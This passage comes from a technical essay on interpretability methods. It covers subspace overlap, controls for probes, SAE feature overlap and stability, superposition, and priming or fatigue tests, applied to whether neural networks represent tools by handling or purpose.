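Once researchers have a subspace for handling and another for purpose, they can measure how far the two coincide. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026) sets out the standard definition. The first principal angle is the smallest angle between any direction in one subspace and any direction in the other. The second is the smallest angle between directions at right angles to the first pair, and so on. If the columns of $U$ and $V$ are perpendicular unit vectors that span the two subspaces, the cosines of these angles are the singular values of $U^\top V$. For two subspaces of $k$ dimensions, a common summary is the average squared cosine,

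$$\text{overlap} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\cos^2\theta_i$$

which is 1 if the subspaces are identical and 0 if they are perpendicular.

In the toy example, the movement and purpose subspaces have an overlap of 0. They might overlap in a network that also represents knives and scissors, because cutting is both what people do with these objects and what they are for. If two planes share exactly one direction and are otherwise perpendicular, the smallest angle between them is 0 degrees, as it would be if they were identical, but their overlap is only 0.5. The smallest angle can therefore show whether the movement and purpose subspaces overlap at all, but the average is needed to measure how much.

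Measured values are hard to interpret without a comparison. *Conceptors for Semantic Steering* (2026) reports an overlap of about 0.34 between subspaces for sentiment and depression, and about 0.19 for sentiment and political leaning. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026), which studies how a Llama model calculates with months and other cyclic concepts, compares its subspaces with 1,000 pairs of random ones. *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* (2026) does the same for the smallest angle and uses the 5th percentile of the random angles as a threshold.

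Subspaces can easily overlap more than random ones, though, because two random $k$-dimensional subspaces of a $d$-dimensional space have an expected overlap of $k/d$, which is tiny in a large model. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) estimated a four-dimensional subspace for a model's persona separately in medicine, code, finance and sports. The average overlap between these was 0.513, about 657 times the chance level of 0.00078. But subspaces for writing style overlapped even more (0.801), and those for topic nearly as much (0.455).

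One could make a similar comparison for tools by estimating one movement subspace from kitchen tools and another from workshop tools, then testing whether the two overlap more than size or material subspaces estimated from the same two sets. If they did, the network would be more likely to have a representation of twisting that applies to both kinds of tools.

### Controls for topic and frequency

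A property a probe decodes may be a by-product of topic, as with the whisk, or of word frequency. Frequent words tend to name everyday things, many of which people handle, so a probe might predict ratings for the hand partly from word frequency. Researchers have three main ways to check for such by-products.

The simplest check is to shuffle the labels, so that "corkscrew" might receive the rating for "cloud", and repeat the analysis many times. Grand and colleagues did this 10,000 times for each combination, and Chen and colleagues did it 1,000 times for each scale. Shuffling shows that a correlation is unlikely to be an accident. It can't rule out topic or frequency as the explanation, because it also breaks their connection with the ratings.

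Holding out whole categories is a better way to test whether a probe relies on topic. For example, researchers could train a probe for hand ratings on clothes, instruments and workshop tools, then test it on kitchen tools. The two studies of sensorimotor ratings instead divided words at random, so a probe tested on "corkscrew" may have learned from "bottle opener". Grand and colleagues had no training set to divide, but they compared animals only with other animals and cities only with other cities, so their scales couldn't succeed just by telling the categories apart.

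*Confidence Without Cause* (2026) uses a stricter test in another field. It trains a probe to predict from a model's activations whether the model is sensitive to misleading shortcuts in physics problems, then tests the probe on families of problems absent from its training data. The probe scored 0.760 on a measure where guessing gives 0.5. A classifier that used only the words of the problem scored 0.651, so the activations added some predictive information, but the wording alone could account for much of the probe's success.

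The third control is to remove whatever simpler facts about the text can explain. If a probe's predictions correlate with human ratings at $r_{PR}$, and the two correlate with some third quantity, such as word frequency, at $r_{PC}$ and $r_{RC}$, the correlation that remains is

$$r_{PR\cdot C} = \frac{r_{PR} - r_{PC}\,r_{RC}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{PC}^2)(1-r_{RC}^2)}}$$

If $r_{PR}$ is 0.6 and the other two correlations are 0.7, correcting for frequency leaves a correlation of only about 0.22. Neither Gupta and colleagues nor Chen and colleagues made this correction when predicting the ratings.

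Regressing out co-occurrence makes little sense for their static word vectors, which consist of little else, but it makes more sense for a language model's activations. Xu, Zhang and colleagues came closest to doing this when they predicted brain responses to pictures from LLaMA's activations and from FastText, a set of static word vectors. They subtracted the variance that FastText explained by itself from the variance that the two explained together, and much of LLaMA's contribution remained. They didn't apply this subtraction to the ratings of objects.

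Even a perfect correction would be hard to interpret, because a text-only model can learn about twisting only from patterns in text, and removing every such pattern would remove twisting as well. A correction can show that a model represents more than which words tend to occur together, but not that it represents something absent from text. Testing a specific rival explanation is more informative. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) trained probes to recover a model's estimate of the hidden state behind a sequence. It compared the results with shuffled and random targets, and with the results expected if the model only tracked its predictions for the next symbol. An equivalent test for corkscrews would check whether a probe for twisting predicts anything that a probe for kitchens and workshops does not.

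A property can also pass every one of these tests without making any difference to what the network does. Suppose that the six-dimensional network recommends kitchenware, and that its output depends on the activation only through

$$\text{output} = \text{opens bottles} - \text{drives screws}$$

A probe would recover the movement of every tool perfectly, but replacing "twist" with "lever" would not change any recommendation. Xu, Zhang and colleagues accept that language models don't necessarily use the representations the study found when producing ordinary text.

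## Counting the features that concepts share

To train a probe, researchers have to name a property such as twisting in advance. They can also leave the property open, list the features that are active for "corkscrew" and for "screwdriver", and count how many are on both lists. If $A$ and $B$ are the lists, the activation overlap is

$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

which is the number of shared features divided by the number active for either concept. It is 1 for identical lists and 0 for lists with nothing in common. Statisticians call it the Jaccard index.

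### What counts as active

Kervadec, Franzon and Baroni (2023), in *Unnatural language processing*, used activation overlap to compare human-written prompts with apparently nonsensical strings that an algorithm had found to work better. They counted individual units of the network, treating a unit as active if its value was above zero for more than 20% of the inputs. Average overlap was 0.33 to 0.66 between prompts of the same kind and 0.13 to 0.26 between prompts of different kinds.

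That cutoff can change the measured overlap a lot. Suppose each feature fires by accident in 5% of sentences, and a researcher runs ten sentences about each concept. If firing once is enough to count as active, each feature has a 40% chance of getting onto a concept's list, and two unrelated concepts will overlap by about 0.25. If a feature has to fire in more than 20% of the sentences, which here means at least three, the chance falls to about 1% and the overlap to 0.006.

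Raising the cutoff on a feature's strength can raise or lower the overlap between two concepts. For example, two concepts with 100 active features each, 40 of them shared, have an overlap of 0.25. If a higher cutoff leaves each concept with 50 features, the overlap rises to 0.43 when 30 of the shared features remain and falls to 0.05 when only 5 do. Reporting the overlap at several cutoffs is therefore safer.

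Lists of different lengths cause another problem. If all 50 features of one concept are among the 100 features of another, the overlap is only 0.5. *The Geometry of Concepts* (2024) lists alternatives, including the overlap coefficient, which divides the number of shared features by the length of the shorter list and would give 1 here.

### How much any two objects share

An SAE might have 16,384 features, of which 100 are active for each of two concepts. If the active features were random draws, the two concepts would share

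$$\frac{100 \times 100}{16{,}384} \approx 0.6$$

features on average. Sharing 40, for an overlap of 40/160 = 0.25, looks enormous by comparison. But a matched pair of unrelated objects might share 30, which gives 30/170 ≈ 0.18. Features such as "physical object" or "singular noun" fire for both pairs, so only the difference of 0.07 bears on whether the first two concepts have a purpose or a movement in common.

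Random draws are a poor baseline because some features fire far more often than others. If feature $i$ is active for a share $p_i$ of all concepts, two independently chosen concepts share

$$\sum_i p_i^2$$

features on average. Twenty general features that are active for 90% of objects contribute about 16 to this sum. In real networks, *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation* (2025) found that nearly 9% of a language model's most active neurons were the same for all 14 classes in a set of encyclopedia entries. The overlap was smaller among SAE features, but didn't disappear.

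Rare features create the opposite problem. When researchers compare two features by the inputs that activate them, the overlap can be low just because the features are rare. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found that random sets of inputs, matched in size to those of rare features, often overlap very little.

### Shovels and yellow shovels

Overlap would be more convincing as a measure of shared meaning if it agreed with people's categories. Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026), in *Beyond a Bag of Features*, tested this mainly on Gemma 3 270M, a small Google model. Their words came from classic experiments on how typical the members of a category seem to people, who find a robin, for example, a more typical bird than a penguin. They put each word into the sentence "This is a …" and grouped the words by the overlap of their features. The groups matched human categories no better than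 groups based on the cosine between ordinary activations. Within categories, overlap was essentially unrelated to typicality.

Their second experiment raises a bigger problem for comparing tools. A yellow shovel is still a shovel, so adding "yellow" should leave the shovel features active and add some for colour. Bolik and colleagues put up to five adjectives before nouns in 200 sequences and looked at which features were active on the noun. Typically, 20% to 60% of the original features switched off, and more switched off as they added adjectives.

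If 60 of the noun's 100 features switch off and 60 others replace them, the overlap between the old and new sets is 40/160 = 0.25, the same score as for the two different concepts in the example above. Researchers who compare "corkscrew" with "screwdriver" therefore need to use the same surrounding words for both and repeat the comparison in many sentences.

Some of the lost features may still matter to the model. In its middle layers, about 60% of them had been active at an earlier layer. Bolik and colleagues also found that SAEs in a toy model kept the old features when they added new ones, provided the SAEs were wide enough, so the losses aren't inevitable. (They are partly inevitable in an SAE with TopK, because a new feature can only become active by pushing another one out.)

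### Features that follow human ratings

*The Grounding Gap* used questionnaires to show that models are better at rating properties than at listing them unprompted. It also looked for single features that follow human ratings. Chlapanis and colleagues began with 426 nouns from published norms, of which 110 were sensorimotor (ten for each of the 11 Lancaster scales), 102 were for internal states, 102 were social and 112 were abstract.

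Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote ten sentences per noun, each ending in that noun and making it easy to guess. One sentence ending in "surprise" was about a birthday that everyone seemed to have forgotten. Removing sentences with the wrong ending left 3,521. Gemma 3 4B and 12B then processed each sentence without its final noun, and the SAE features were recorded at the point where the model was about to produce the missing word.

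A feature became a candidate for a category if its median activation over a noun's sentences was above zero for at least five of the category's nouns. Some candidates may have responded to the theme of the sentences, since the instructions to Gemini included a theme such as "visual perception".

The second stage removed that worry by putting the 751 nouns from the rating questionnaire into three general prompts that asked for a word's properties. Chlapanis and colleagues averaged each candidate feature's activation at the end of these prompts and correlated it with people's ratings on the 14 dimensions. For most dimensions, the best feature reached a correlation of 0.6 to 0.8. Correlations were lower for space, quantity and time. Some features matched people's ratings better than the model's own ratings did, particularly for sensory dimensions, which these two small models rated poorly.

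The candidates came from separate norms so that the test nouns would not influence which features entered the pool. But the best candidate for each dimension appears to have won on the same 751 nouns that supplied its reported score. Picking the winner this way inflates the score somewhat. If $N$ features had nothing to do with a rating, the highest of their correlations over $n$ nouns would be roughly

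$$\sqrt{\frac{2 \ln N}{n}}$$

or 0.16 for 10,000 features and 751 nouns. Features that fire for only a handful of nouns can exceed this by luck, but luck is an unlikely explanation for 0.6 to 0.8. A test on new nouns would probably lower the correlations without removing them.

It is harder to tell what the features respond to. Many of the best ones are not on Neuronpedia, a public website for inspecting features, so Chlapanis and colleagues describe the best ones available there. The sensory feature had a correlation of 0.575 with human ratings, and Claude Opus 4.6 described it as responding to edible foods and the experience of eating. The self-motion feature, with a correlation of 0.426, seemed to respond to forceful or momentous events. The features also fired for some words outside their categories.

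A pure food detector, which would have a mediocre rank correlation with taste ratings, can do much better on the ordinary correlation used here. Suppose that 10% of nouns name foods, that foods have an average taste rating of 5 and other things 1, and that ratings within each group have a standard deviation of 1. A feature that is on for every food and off for everything else then correlates with taste at

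$$\sqrt{\frac{4^2 \times 0.1 \times 0.9}{4^2 \times 0.1 \times 0.9 + 1}} \approx 0.77$$

although it cannot tell a lemon from a potato. Topic would explain that correlation completely. One could check for this by correlating the feature with taste ratings among foods only.

None of the 14 dimensions concerns the hand or an object's purpose, so the analysis leaves the corkscrew where it was.

### Retraining the SAE

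An SAE's training starts from random numbers set by a seed, and different seeds can produce different features from the same activations. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, changing only the seed. They counted a feature as reappearing in another SAE if that SAE had a decoder direction whose cosine similarity to the feature's own was at least 0.7. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other SAEs, but many features reappeared in nearly all of them and a smaller group in almost none.

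Automatic descriptions mentioned substrings, or pieces of words, in 38.9% of cases for the unstable features, compared with 11.3% for the stable ones. Removing unstable features also harmed the reconstruction and the model's predictions much less than removing stable ones, even when Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many unstable features to allow for how rarely they fire.

Stability depends heavily on the settings. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), about 64% of features were stable when the SAE used 64 features at a time, 56% when it used 128, and almost none when it used 256. The amount of training data also matters, as Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) found for Gemma 2 2B in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*. An SAE trained on the activations from 5 million tokens (words or pieces of words) reproduced only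 2% of the features of one trained on 500 million, and an SAE trained on 50 million reproduced 29%, though both reconstructed the activations nearly as well as the one trained on 500 million.

These percentages aren't directly comparable because they come from different matching rules. Ghosh and colleagues matched features one to one and compared both encoder and decoder directions. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) gives a strict rule of this kind, in which both comparisons must give the same match and both cosines must exceed 0.7.

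Activation overlap compares two concepts within one SAE, so it doesn't require the same features to reappear in another. The difference in overlap between a related pair and its control could be 0.07 in every SAE, even if different features produced it each time, or it could be 0.07 in one SAE and zero in the next. Researchers who report such a difference should therefore train several SAEs and show how much it varies. Gerasimov and colleagues also found that the unstable features of different runs lie in much the same subspace, so comparing subspaces may work where counting individual features fails.

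### One property, several features

Some properties come in degrees, such as how far an object is turned in use. A door key makes a quarter turn, a jar lid perhaps half a turn, and a corkscrew several. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) found in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* that Llama 3.1 8B's activations for ages, temperatures and colours lie along smooth curves or surfaces, which they call manifolds. If activations for the amount of turning also lay along a curve, an SAE could represent that curve in several ways.

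In the simplest case, the same few features span the space containing the curve and are active at every point on it. The SAE can also tile the curve, with one feature for small turns and another for large ones. The key and the corkscrew would then share no turning feature, even though the network represents both on the same curve. In a third arrangement, dilution, many partly redundant features are active at each point. Bhalla and colleagues found mixtures of these arrangements. They add that an SAE can divide the same curve in many equally good ways, which would help explain why training with a new seed produces new features.

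Tiling leaves a shared property out of the count, whereas dilution causes it to be counted more than once. In the control pair, where each concept has 100 features and 30 are shared, one additional shared feature for twisting raises the overlap from 0.176 to 0.183. If the SAE uses ten redundant features for twisting, the overlap rises to 0.25. So the difference of 0.07 in the example could mean that two concepts share ten additional properties or only one.

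Some features are near-duplicates. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* (2026) compared the features of an SAE for CLIP by the inputs on which they fire, and found that about 1,700 overlapped by more than 0.5 with a neighbouring feature. Bhalla and colleagues suggest looking for groups of features that tend to fire together or to exclude each other, and treating each group as one object. On artificial data with known curves, the groups matched the curves well. To compare tools, one could count the groups they share instead of the features, but the count would be ambiguous again if a feature belonged to several groups.

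### What superposition does to similarity scores

Researchers could avoid SAEs altogether and compare the raw activations, but superposition distorts that comparison. If concept 1 has features with strengths $a_i$ and concept 2 has strengths $b_i$, and $W_i$ is the direction of feature $i$ with length 1, the dot product of the two activations is

$$\mathbf{x}\cdot\mathbf{y} = \sum_i a_i b_i + \sum_{i \neq j} a_i b_j\, (W_i \cdot W_j)$$

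The first sum counts what the concepts share, and the second is interference.

With 100 features of strength 1 per concept and random directions in 2,500 dimensions, interference typically shifts the cosine by about 0.02, while one shared feature adds only 0.01. Interference in real networks is probably worse for counting shared features because it isn't random. Prieto and colleagues found that words that often occur together get aligned directions, so two tools from the same kitchen could look similar without sharing any feature.

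In *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition*, Liu, Issa and colleagues (2026) considered two networks that contain the same $n$ features but compress them into $m$ neurons in unrelated ways. When $m$ is much smaller than $n$, representational similarity analysis gives a score of about $m/n$. With 1,000 neurons and 10,000 features, the score is around 0.1, even though the features are identical. In their simulations, two networks that shared only some features could score higher than two with identical features, if the identical pair was more tightly compressed.

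Liu and colleagues acknowledge that unrelated packing is a worst case, since networks with similar training may pack features in similar ways. Still, a low similarity score between a text-only network and one trained on images doesn't show that they represent corkscrews with different features. In simulations, comparing SAE features instead of raw activations restored much of the lost agreement. SAE features from pretrained networks also agreed better than raw activations.

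This is compatible with the finding by Bolik and colleagues that SAE overlap matches human categories no better than raw cosines do, because the two results concern different comparisons. Removing interference helps show that two networks have the same features, but those features may still group birds differently than people do. Bolik and colleagues also recorded only whether a feature was on, not how strongly.

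### Pairs that differ in one respect

The most informative experiment would use pairs of objects that share only a purpose or only a movement, and compare each pair with a control pair matched for topic and appearance. A small example with the corkscrew might look like this.

| Paired with the corkscrew | Same purpose | Same movement | Usual setting | Looks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screwdriver | No | Yes | Workshop | Handle and metal shaft |
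| Chisel | No | No | Workshop | Handle and metal shaft |
| Bottle opener | Yes | No | Bar or kitchen | Small metal tool |
| Ice tongs | No | No | Bar or kitchen | Small metal tool |

The evidence for manipulation is the corkscrew's overlap with the screwdriver minus its overlap with the chisel:

$$\Delta_M = J(\text{corkscrew}, \text{screwdriver}) - J(\text{corkscrew}, \text{chisel})$$

The corresponding difference for the bottle opener and the ice tongs is the evidence for object function. If, across many such sets, $\Delta_M$ were near zero and the function difference were clearly positive, the network would group tools by purpose more than by handling.

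An experiment on text needs pairs of concepts matched for spelling as well as topic. "Corkscrew" and "screwdriver", for example, both contain "screw", so features for pieces of words could raise their overlap even if no feature for the twisting motion contributed. "Gimlet", a small tool that one twists into wood, avoids this problem, but the word also names a cocktail. Photographs would remove the shared letters but make appearance part of the input.

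The test also needs many sets. If a shared movement adds only one feature, it raises the overlap by about 0.007. If $\Delta_M$ varies between sets with a standard deviation of 0.05 for unrelated reasons, researchers would need about 400 sets for an 80% chance of detecting the effect at the usual 5% level. A more precise method would be to find the features that the screwdriver shares with the corkscrew but the chisel lacks, then check whether those features also fire for jar lids and doorknobs.

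Much of the material for matching already exists. *Object Space is Embodied* (2024) compares 22 everyday objects by people's ratings of how they handle them, and separately by their activations in AlexNet, an image-recognition network. Researchers could use similar comparisons to find objects that differ in handling but look about equally alike. They could start with the pairs that Yee and colleagues and Buxbaum and Saffran used with people.

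No published study seems to have applied this design to the features of a neural network. *Fine-grained knowledge about manipulable objects is well-predicted by contrastive language image pre-training*, by Walbrin, Sossounov and colleagues, comes closest. It uses CLIP to predict where objects fall on dimensions derived from human judgements. But CLIP could use an object's shape to predict how people handle it, or the setting to predict its purpose. Ruling that out would require matched pairs.

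## Whether exposure to one concept changes the response to another

Overlap counts depend on which features a researcher treats as active. Adaptation tests avoid that choice, but fMRI adaptation relies on neural fatigue, which a trained network doesn't have. If the network processes "screwdriver" and then "corkscrew" as separate inputs, its activations for "corkscrew" are the same as if it had never processed "screwdriver". *Integrating Linguistic Theory and Neural Language Models* (2022) notes that priming experiments don't carry over naturally to language models for much the same reason.

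As a substitute, researchers have trained the network briefly on the first item, put that item earlier in the same input, or added a rule that weakens recently active units.

| Test | What exposure changes | What stays the same | What researchers measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| fMRI adaptation | How readily neurons respond | Most connections between neurons | Blood oxygen in a region |
| Brief training | The weights, which are the numbers that training adjusts | The test input | How predictable the second item is |
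| Priming in a prompt | The input | The weights | How predictable the second item is |
| Simulated suppression | A temporary state of each unit | The weights and the test input | The activity of the units |

### Training briefly on the first item

Prasad, van Schijndel and Linzen (2019) applied the first substitute to grammar in *Using Priming to Uncover the Organization of Syntactic Representations*. They further trained each of 75 LSTMs, an older type of language model, on 20 sentences with the same structure, then measured how much the surprisal of 50 new sentences fell. Five of their seven structures contained a relative clause, as in "The conspiracy that the employee welcomed divided the country". The other two used nearly the same words but joined two verbs with "and".

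After training on any of the seven structures, the models' surprisal fell more for new sentences with that structure than for sentences with the same content words but a different structure. Training on one kind of relative clause also lowered surprisal more for other kinds than for sentences without a relative clause. Prasad and colleagues took this as evidence that the models group sentences by abstract properties.

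A short derivation shows what kind of similarity this test detects. Let $\theta$ be the network's weights, and let $L_p$ and $L_t$ be its losses on the training item $p$ and the test item $t$. (For a language model, the loss is the surprisal, up to a constant factor.) One step of gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ changes the weights to

$$\theta' = \theta - \eta\,\nabla L_p(\theta)$$

If the step is small, the loss on the test item becomes

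$$L_t(\theta') \approx L_t(\theta) + \nabla L_t \cdot (\theta' - \theta) = L_t(\theta) - \eta\,\nabla L_p \cdot \nabla L_t$$

so it falls by about $\eta\,\nabla L_p \cdot \nabla L_t$. Each gradient lists how the loss would change if each weight increased slightly. Their inner product is large when both items call for the same changes to the same weights. Training on 20 sentences adds up many such steps, and the gradients change along the way, so there the formula is only a guide.

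The inner product also grows with the length of each gradient, and surprising items tend to have longer gradients. This probably explains why Prasad and colleagues found larger drops for structures that were initially more surprising. They used regression to remove this trend before comparing structures.

### Shared weights without shared activity

Two items can share a lot of activity without helping each other in this test. Suppose that a layer multiplies its input activation $\mathbf{x}$ by a matrix of weights. If $\boldsymbol{\delta}$ is the error signal, meaning the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output, that layer contributes

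$$(\boldsymbol{\delta}_p \cdot \boldsymbol{\delta}_t)\,(\mathbf{x}_p \cdot \mathbf{x}_t)$$

to the inner product of the gradients. The second factor measures shared activity. The first measures whether the two items require the same change in the output, and it can be zero or negative.

In the six-direction network from the earlier example, the corkscrew shares two active directions with the bottle opener (kitchen and opening bottles) and one with the screwdriver (twisting). Suppose the network has to predict "twist" for the corkscrew and screwdriver and "lever" for the bottle opener, and initially gives each word a probability of 50%. The error signal is then (−0.5, 0.5) when the right word is "twist" and (0.5, −0.5) when it is "lever". After one training step on the corkscrew, the loss for the screwdriver falls by $0.5 \times 1 = 0.5$ times the learning rate. The loss for the bottle opener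 rises by $0.5 \times 2 = 1$ times the learning rate, even though the bottle opener shares more active directions with the corkscrew.

If the network has to predict "open" or "drive" instead, the results reverse. The loss falls by 1 for the bottle opener and rises by 0.5 for the screwdriver. The activations are unchanged, so the training sentences can partly determine whether the network seems to group tools by handling or by purpose.

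Any fall in surprisal also needs a control. Suppose that the surprisal of "corkscrew" in some sentence is 8.0 bits. Training on an object that people handle in the same way lowers it to 7.2 bits. A fresh copy of the network, trained on an unrelated object, reaches 7.5 bits, perhaps because any practice with short sentences about objects helps. The specific effect is

$$(8.0 - 7.2) - (8.0 - 7.5) = 0.3 \text{ bits}$$

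which makes "corkscrew" about $2^{0.3} \approx 1.23$ times as probable as it is after the control. Without the control, one would have reported 0.8 bits.

Effects on unrelated material also occur in large models. *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it* (2025) used 1,320 texts to show that a model that learns a new fact can then apply it in contexts where it doesn't belong. The probability the model assigned to a text's key words before training predicted the size of this effect. The derivation gives one reason to expect such a link, since those probabilities affect the length of the gradient.

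### What scrambled sentences can do

Even the remaining 0.3 bits may have nothing to do with how people handle the objects. Kodner and Gupta (2020), in *Overestimation of Syntactic Representation in Neural Language Models*, repeated the experiment on relative clauses while ruling out any use of sentence structure. They first used models that only count sequences of up to four words, then used LSTMs again but put the words of each training sentence in random order. In both cases, for six of the seven sentence types, training on one type lowered surprisal more for sentences of that type than for others.

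These effects were smaller than the original ones, so structure could still explain the difference. Kodner and Gupta think word order and similar vocabulary together explain it. They also point out that Prasad and colleagues never said how large an effect must be to count as evidence of structure.

Prasad and colleagues had anticipated part of the problem. They used different content words in the training and test sentences, and compared their models with new ones that had seen only the 20 sentences. For structures that share words such as "that" or "by", the fully trained models separated matching from non-matching sentences more sharply than the new models did. For relative clauses as a whole, which have no word in common, the fully trained models did no better. Prasad and colleagues suspect that the new models relied on "and", which appeared in every comparison sentence and in none with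 a relative clause. The absence of "and" may therefore have been enough to make relative clauses look like an abstract category.

Experiments on tools need a different control, because a scrambled sentence about a screwdriver still contains the word "screwdriver". One could instead use the same sentence twice, once with "screwdriver" and once with "chisel", so that the surrounding words can't explain a difference in the response.

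### Priming in a prompt

The second substitute leaves the weights alone. Misra, Ettinger and Rayz (2020), in *Exploring BERT's Sensitivity to Lexical Cues using Tests from Semantic Priming*, put a single word in front of a sentence with a gap. For example, they put either "airplane" or "table" before "I wanted to become a …" and measured the surprisal of "pilot" in the gap. If $T$ is the target, $R$ the related word, $U$ the unrelated word and $C$ the sentence, their measure is

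$$F = \text{surprisal}(T \mid U, C) - \text{surprisal}(T \mid R, C)$$

which is positive if the related word makes the target more predictable. The unrelated word acts as the control, just as the unrelated object does in the training example.

One study tested 2,112 sets of words from a large collection of human priming experiments, each in 11 sentences that ranged from giving no clue about the missing word to making it almost certain. Related words generally made the missing word easier to predict, but mainly when the rest of the sentence did little to narrow down the options. When the sentence gave no clue, the most helpful words were synonyms or opposites of the missing word, or members of the same category.

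In more predictable sentences, a related word often made the target less likely. One sentence was about cooking eggs, something else, and toast. After "meteorite", the larger of the two BERT models gave "bacon" a probability of 0.78. After "pork", "bacon" was not among the five most likely words, the fifth of which had a probability of 0.03, so $F$ was about −4.5 bits or lower. $F$ is therefore not a reliable measure of shared features, since bacon has more in common with pork than with meteorites.

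A positive $F$ is hard to interpret too. The first word is still in the input when the model fills the gap, so the model can use any connection it has learned between the two words, such as the one between "airplane" and "pilot", even though an airplane and a pilot don't share a purpose, a shape or a way of being handled. Human priming has a similar weakness. In *Predicting Lexical Priming Effects from Distributional Semantic Similarities*, Günther, Dudschig and Kaup (2016) found that word similarity calculated from text alone predicted how fast people recognised a word after reading another. One of their two text-based measures predicted this in both experiments, but the other, LSA, did so in only one.

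In *Overlap in meaning is a stronger predictor of semantic activation in GPT-3*, Digutsch and Kosinski (2023) found stronger priming for pairs like "lime" and "lemon" than for pairs like "sour" and "lemon", and overlap in meaning mattered more for GPT-3 than for people. This suggests that priming in large models involves more than loose association. But limes and lemons look alike, taste alike and go into the same drinks, so overlap in meaning combines sensory and functional properties, which a test on tools would have to separate.

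Repeating a word should produce the largest effect. According to *Automatic or Controlled?* (2026), 40 people classified words faster when the words were repeated, and the benefit faded as the gap between repetitions grew. In base models, which are trained only to predict text, the benefit did not fade. In some instruct models, which are trained further to follow instructions, repetition interfered with the response. Identical word pairs caused a similar problem in Geng and Schnur's brain scans.

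Shared words also strongly influence priming for grammar. *Do Language Models Exhibit Human-like Structural Priming Effects?* (2024) lists a shared preposition among the strongest predictors of the effect and similarity of meaning as a relatively weak one. In *Patterns of Priming in Production*, Pucci, Li and Sinclair (2026) had seven models complete sentences such as "The man saved the …" after reading another sentence. The models copied the earlier sentence's structure more often if the new sentence reused one of its nouns, and the completions that copied the structure also repeated more of its words and meaning. So if a sentence about a screwdriver makes "corkscrew" more likely, the cause could be a word in that sentence, such as "turn".

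### Giving the units fatigue

Vinken, Boix and Kreiman (2020), in *Incorporating intrinsic suppression in deep neural networks captures dynamics of adaptation*, built the missing fatigue into AlexNet, the image-recognition network. They gave each unit a state $s_t$ that follows its recent responses $r_t$:

$$s_t = \alpha s_{t-1} + (1-\alpha)\, r_{t-1}$$

$$r_t = \mathrm{ReLU}(b + W x_t - \beta s_t)$$

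Here $W x_t$ is the weighted input to the unit and $b$ is a constant. Vinken and colleagues mostly used $\alpha = 0.96$, which makes fatigue build up and fade gradually, and $\beta = 0.7$, which sets how strongly fatigue weakens the unit.

In the six-direction network, long exposure to the corkscrew would lower the response of each of its three units from 1 to $1/(1 + 0.7) \approx 0.59$. The rule then subtracts this drop of about 0.41 from each of these units' responses to other objects. The bottle opener, which shares two of the units, produces a total response of 2.18 instead of 3, and the screwdriver, which shares one, produces 2.59. Unlike the training test, this test puts the bottle opener closer than the screwdriver to the corkscrew, whatever word the network has to predict.

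Rigotti and Fusi (2016), in *Estimating the dimensionality of neural responses with fMRI Repetition Suppression*, derived a general version of this result for a simple model of tired neurons. To a first approximation, the drop in the response to item $t$ after item $p$ is proportional to

$$\sum_i f_i(p)\, f_i(t)$$

where $f_i$ is the response of neuron $i$. This is the inner product of two patterns of activity, whereas the training test gives the inner product of two gradients. They checked the idea only in simulations.

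AlexNet with fatigue responded less to a face if it had just processed the same face than if it had just processed a different one. On a normalised scale, the difference was 0.07, compared with 0.11 for neurons recorded in a monkey. After long exposure to a male face, a face only 20% of the way from male to female was classified as gender-neutral, similar to the effect people experience.

However, the link between suppression and shared activity was much weaker than in the toy network. In most layers, Vinken and colleagues found only slightly more suppression for pairs of images with more similar activations, and in one layer they found no such relationship. Units in deeper layers receive weakened signals from the layers before them, so their suppression depends less on their own recent activity. Some units even responded more after adaptation, because the units that normally inhibit them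 were fatigued. Fatigue could therefore also explain an increase in activity, such as the one Yee and colleagues found for objects of similar shape.

The network is also relevant to whether expectation explains fMRI adaptation. Neurons in one visual area of rats respond more to a rare image among repetitions of a common one than to an equally rare image among many different ones. The later layers of AlexNet showed the same pattern, although nothing in the network predicts which image comes next, so surprise isn't needed to produce it. The varied images fatigue more of the units that respond to the rare image.

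Simulated suppression is a somewhat indirect way to study a network itself. Researchers who can add fatigue to every unit can also read every activation, so they could calculate the overlap directly. They also choose how strong the fatigue is. Vinken and colleagues lowered $\beta$ to 0.1 to match human performance in one experiment, and *Noisy models of the ventral stream reveal the impact of recurrence* uses 0.06 in another network. Simulated suppression is more useful for checking the method used on brains, because in a network researchers can compare the overlap inferred from suppression with the actual overlap.

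### Tests on purpose and handling

None of these experiments pairs two objects because they share a purpose or a hand movement. The closest examples are a small part of the data that Misra and colleagues used: 73 pairs labelled "functional property", such as "bell" and "ring", and 35 labelled "instrument", such as "bow" and "arrow". When the sentence gave no clue, both kinds helped less than synonyms did. But ringing is what a bell does, and people use a bow and an arrow together, so neither kind of pair can show whether a network represents two different tools as serving the same purpose.

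A better experiment could use a made-up word with matched pairs like those suggested for counting features. Researchers could train one copy of a model on "A screwdriver is a blicket" and another on "A chisel is a blicket", then compare how likely each copy is to complete "A corkscrew is a" with "blicket". Both copies learn to predict the same word, so their error signals at the output should be similar, and the difference between the copies should depend mostly on how much activity the corkscrew shares with each tool at the output. Replacing the screwdriver and chisel with a bottle opener and ice tongs would test purpose in the same way.

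Such an effect would not show that the model uses the shared representation for anything else. Language models often choose the wrong verb form after a rare type of relative clause, as in "The farmer that the parents love swims". Prasad and colleagues tested whether models make fewer of these mistakes when they treat the rare type as similar to the common ones, since they could then apply what they had learned from the common types. The measured similarity did not significantly correlate with accuracy.

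## What happens when a feature is removed or amplified

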